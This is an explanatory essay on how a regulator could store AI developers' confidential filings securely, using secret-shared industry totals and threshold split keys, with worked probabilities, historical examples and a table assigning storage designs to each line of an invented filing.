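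A thief would have to break into all three bodies that hold parts of a company's figure to learn it. If each has a 5% yearly chance of a breach and the breaches are independent, the chance that all three are breached in the same year is one in 8,000. The chance would be higher if all three ran the same software, or if one person could order them all to hand over their parts. At least one of the bodies should therefore be outside the executive branch, such as GAO or a university. The total can also help narrow down what one company reported, especially for a rival that subtracts its own figure.

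Organizations have used this kind of method on real data. In 2016 the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, collected pay data on about 112,600 workers from 69 employers. Neither Boston University nor the council could read an employer's figures from the data it held alone, and they combined only the totals. These showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. In 2015 researchers in Estonia linked ten million tax records with half a million education records to study whether students with jobs were failing to graduate on time. Both projects produced usable statistics, but as far as is publicly known, neither had to withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

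Industry totals suit annual reports to the legislature much better than they suit supervision. A regulator that sees only totals can't check an individual figure or notice that one developer typed 310,000 instead of 310. It also can't tell which company a change came from, and it would miss changes that cancel out, such as Developer A adding 100,000 chips while Developer B cut 100,000. Chan and colleagues stress that their metrics are most useful in combination. For example, a company that lets AI settle more of its big decisions while defects in AI-generated work are rising is a serious concern, but totals can't show whether both happened at the same company.

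### A key that no official holds alone

An agency that has to store full reports can still prevent any one person from opening them by encrypting each filing, splitting the decryption key into parts, and giving each part to a different official.

A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The agency draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. The first official gets the line's height after one step, which is 11. The second gets 15 and the third gets 19. Any two of them can work out the line and follow it back to 7. One official knows only one point, and a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. To require three officials, the agency would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaves every possible key equally likely until enough officials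 combine their points.

The agency has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of delay. Suppose five officials hold parts, each part has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, independent of the others, and each official can be reached at short notice 80% of the time.

| Officials needed | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough parts | Chance that enough officials can be reached |
|---|---|---|
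| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 32.8% |

Requiring every keyholder to take part is a bad idea even without an emergency. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members invent these systems, ran an election in which three trustees each held a share of the key and all three shares were needed to count the votes. One trustee lost his share, so nobody could count them. The association reran the election and decided to require only two of the three shares from then on.

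The US government tried split keys in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. NIST and the Treasury each held half of every chip's key, so the police could listen only if both agreed. The scheme failed because few people wanted such a phone and the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to bypass the escrow. Nobody is known to have stolen the halves. A more encouraging example is the main key that secures the internet's address system. Since 2010, its operator has needed at least three outside volunteers present each time it uses the key, about four times a year. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe postponed one of these sessions by several days.

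A split key protects filings in storage, but once three officials have opened one, an intruder in the computer displaying it can copy the text. The system also depends on the officials checking each request. If opening filings becomes routine, the second and third officials will approve every request without asking why, and requiring their approval will slow the agency down without protecting the filings.

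### Which design suits which report?

Routine quarterly figures can wait, so the agency can afford to keep very little of them. Incident reports are different because someone may have to act the same day. Applied to the invented filing, the designs might work out like this:

| Line in the invented filing | What the agency keeps | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of research that AI led | The exact figure | How the company worked it out, with a fingerprint on file |
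| 2. How the company used its compute | Bands, plus an industry total from secret sharing | The exact figures, for examiners to read on site |
| 3. Compute as a share of R&D spending | A band | The accounts |
| 4. Decisions that AI settled | The number | Survey answers and comments |
| 5. Gain in efficiency | The figure and two tick boxes for its cause | Any description of the method |
| 6. Attempts at subversion | Number and severity | The full record of each attempt, for examiners to read promptly |
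| 7. Failing filter | A full description behind a split key, deleted after the repair | A copy, with a fingerprint on file |
| 8. Start of the next training run | The quarter, not the month | The exact date |

The exact figure in line 1 is worth keeping because it supports comparisons over time, and some companies publish theirs anyway. A thief would learn much less from lines 2 to 5 than from the original filing. An examiner who saw something odd in those lines could visit the developer within a few days, which is soon enough for questions about a trend over several quarters.

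Line 7 is the one where storing less could do real harm. If other developers use a similar filter, the regulator has to warn them, and it can't do that with only a code number. On-site reading would be too slow unless an examiner already worked at the company. The developer should immediately send a full description, encrypted so that any two of five officials on call can open it together.

Regulators also need evidence quickly when they issue an emergency order. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If all the evidence were in the developer's building, the regulator would depend on the company it was trying to stop for access. If the developer argued about access for two days,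 the government's lawyers would have one day left to prepare the case. Resident examiners would help, as would a rule requiring developers to hand over specified records within hours during an emergency.

Sometimes a developer can't provide its records when the regulator needs them. An attacker who controls its network might have locked or altered the records, or might be reading the company's messages to the regulator. The agency's copy could then be the only reliable one. Developers should therefore have a way to report serious incidents without using their own network, and the agency should keep those reports at least until the incident is over.
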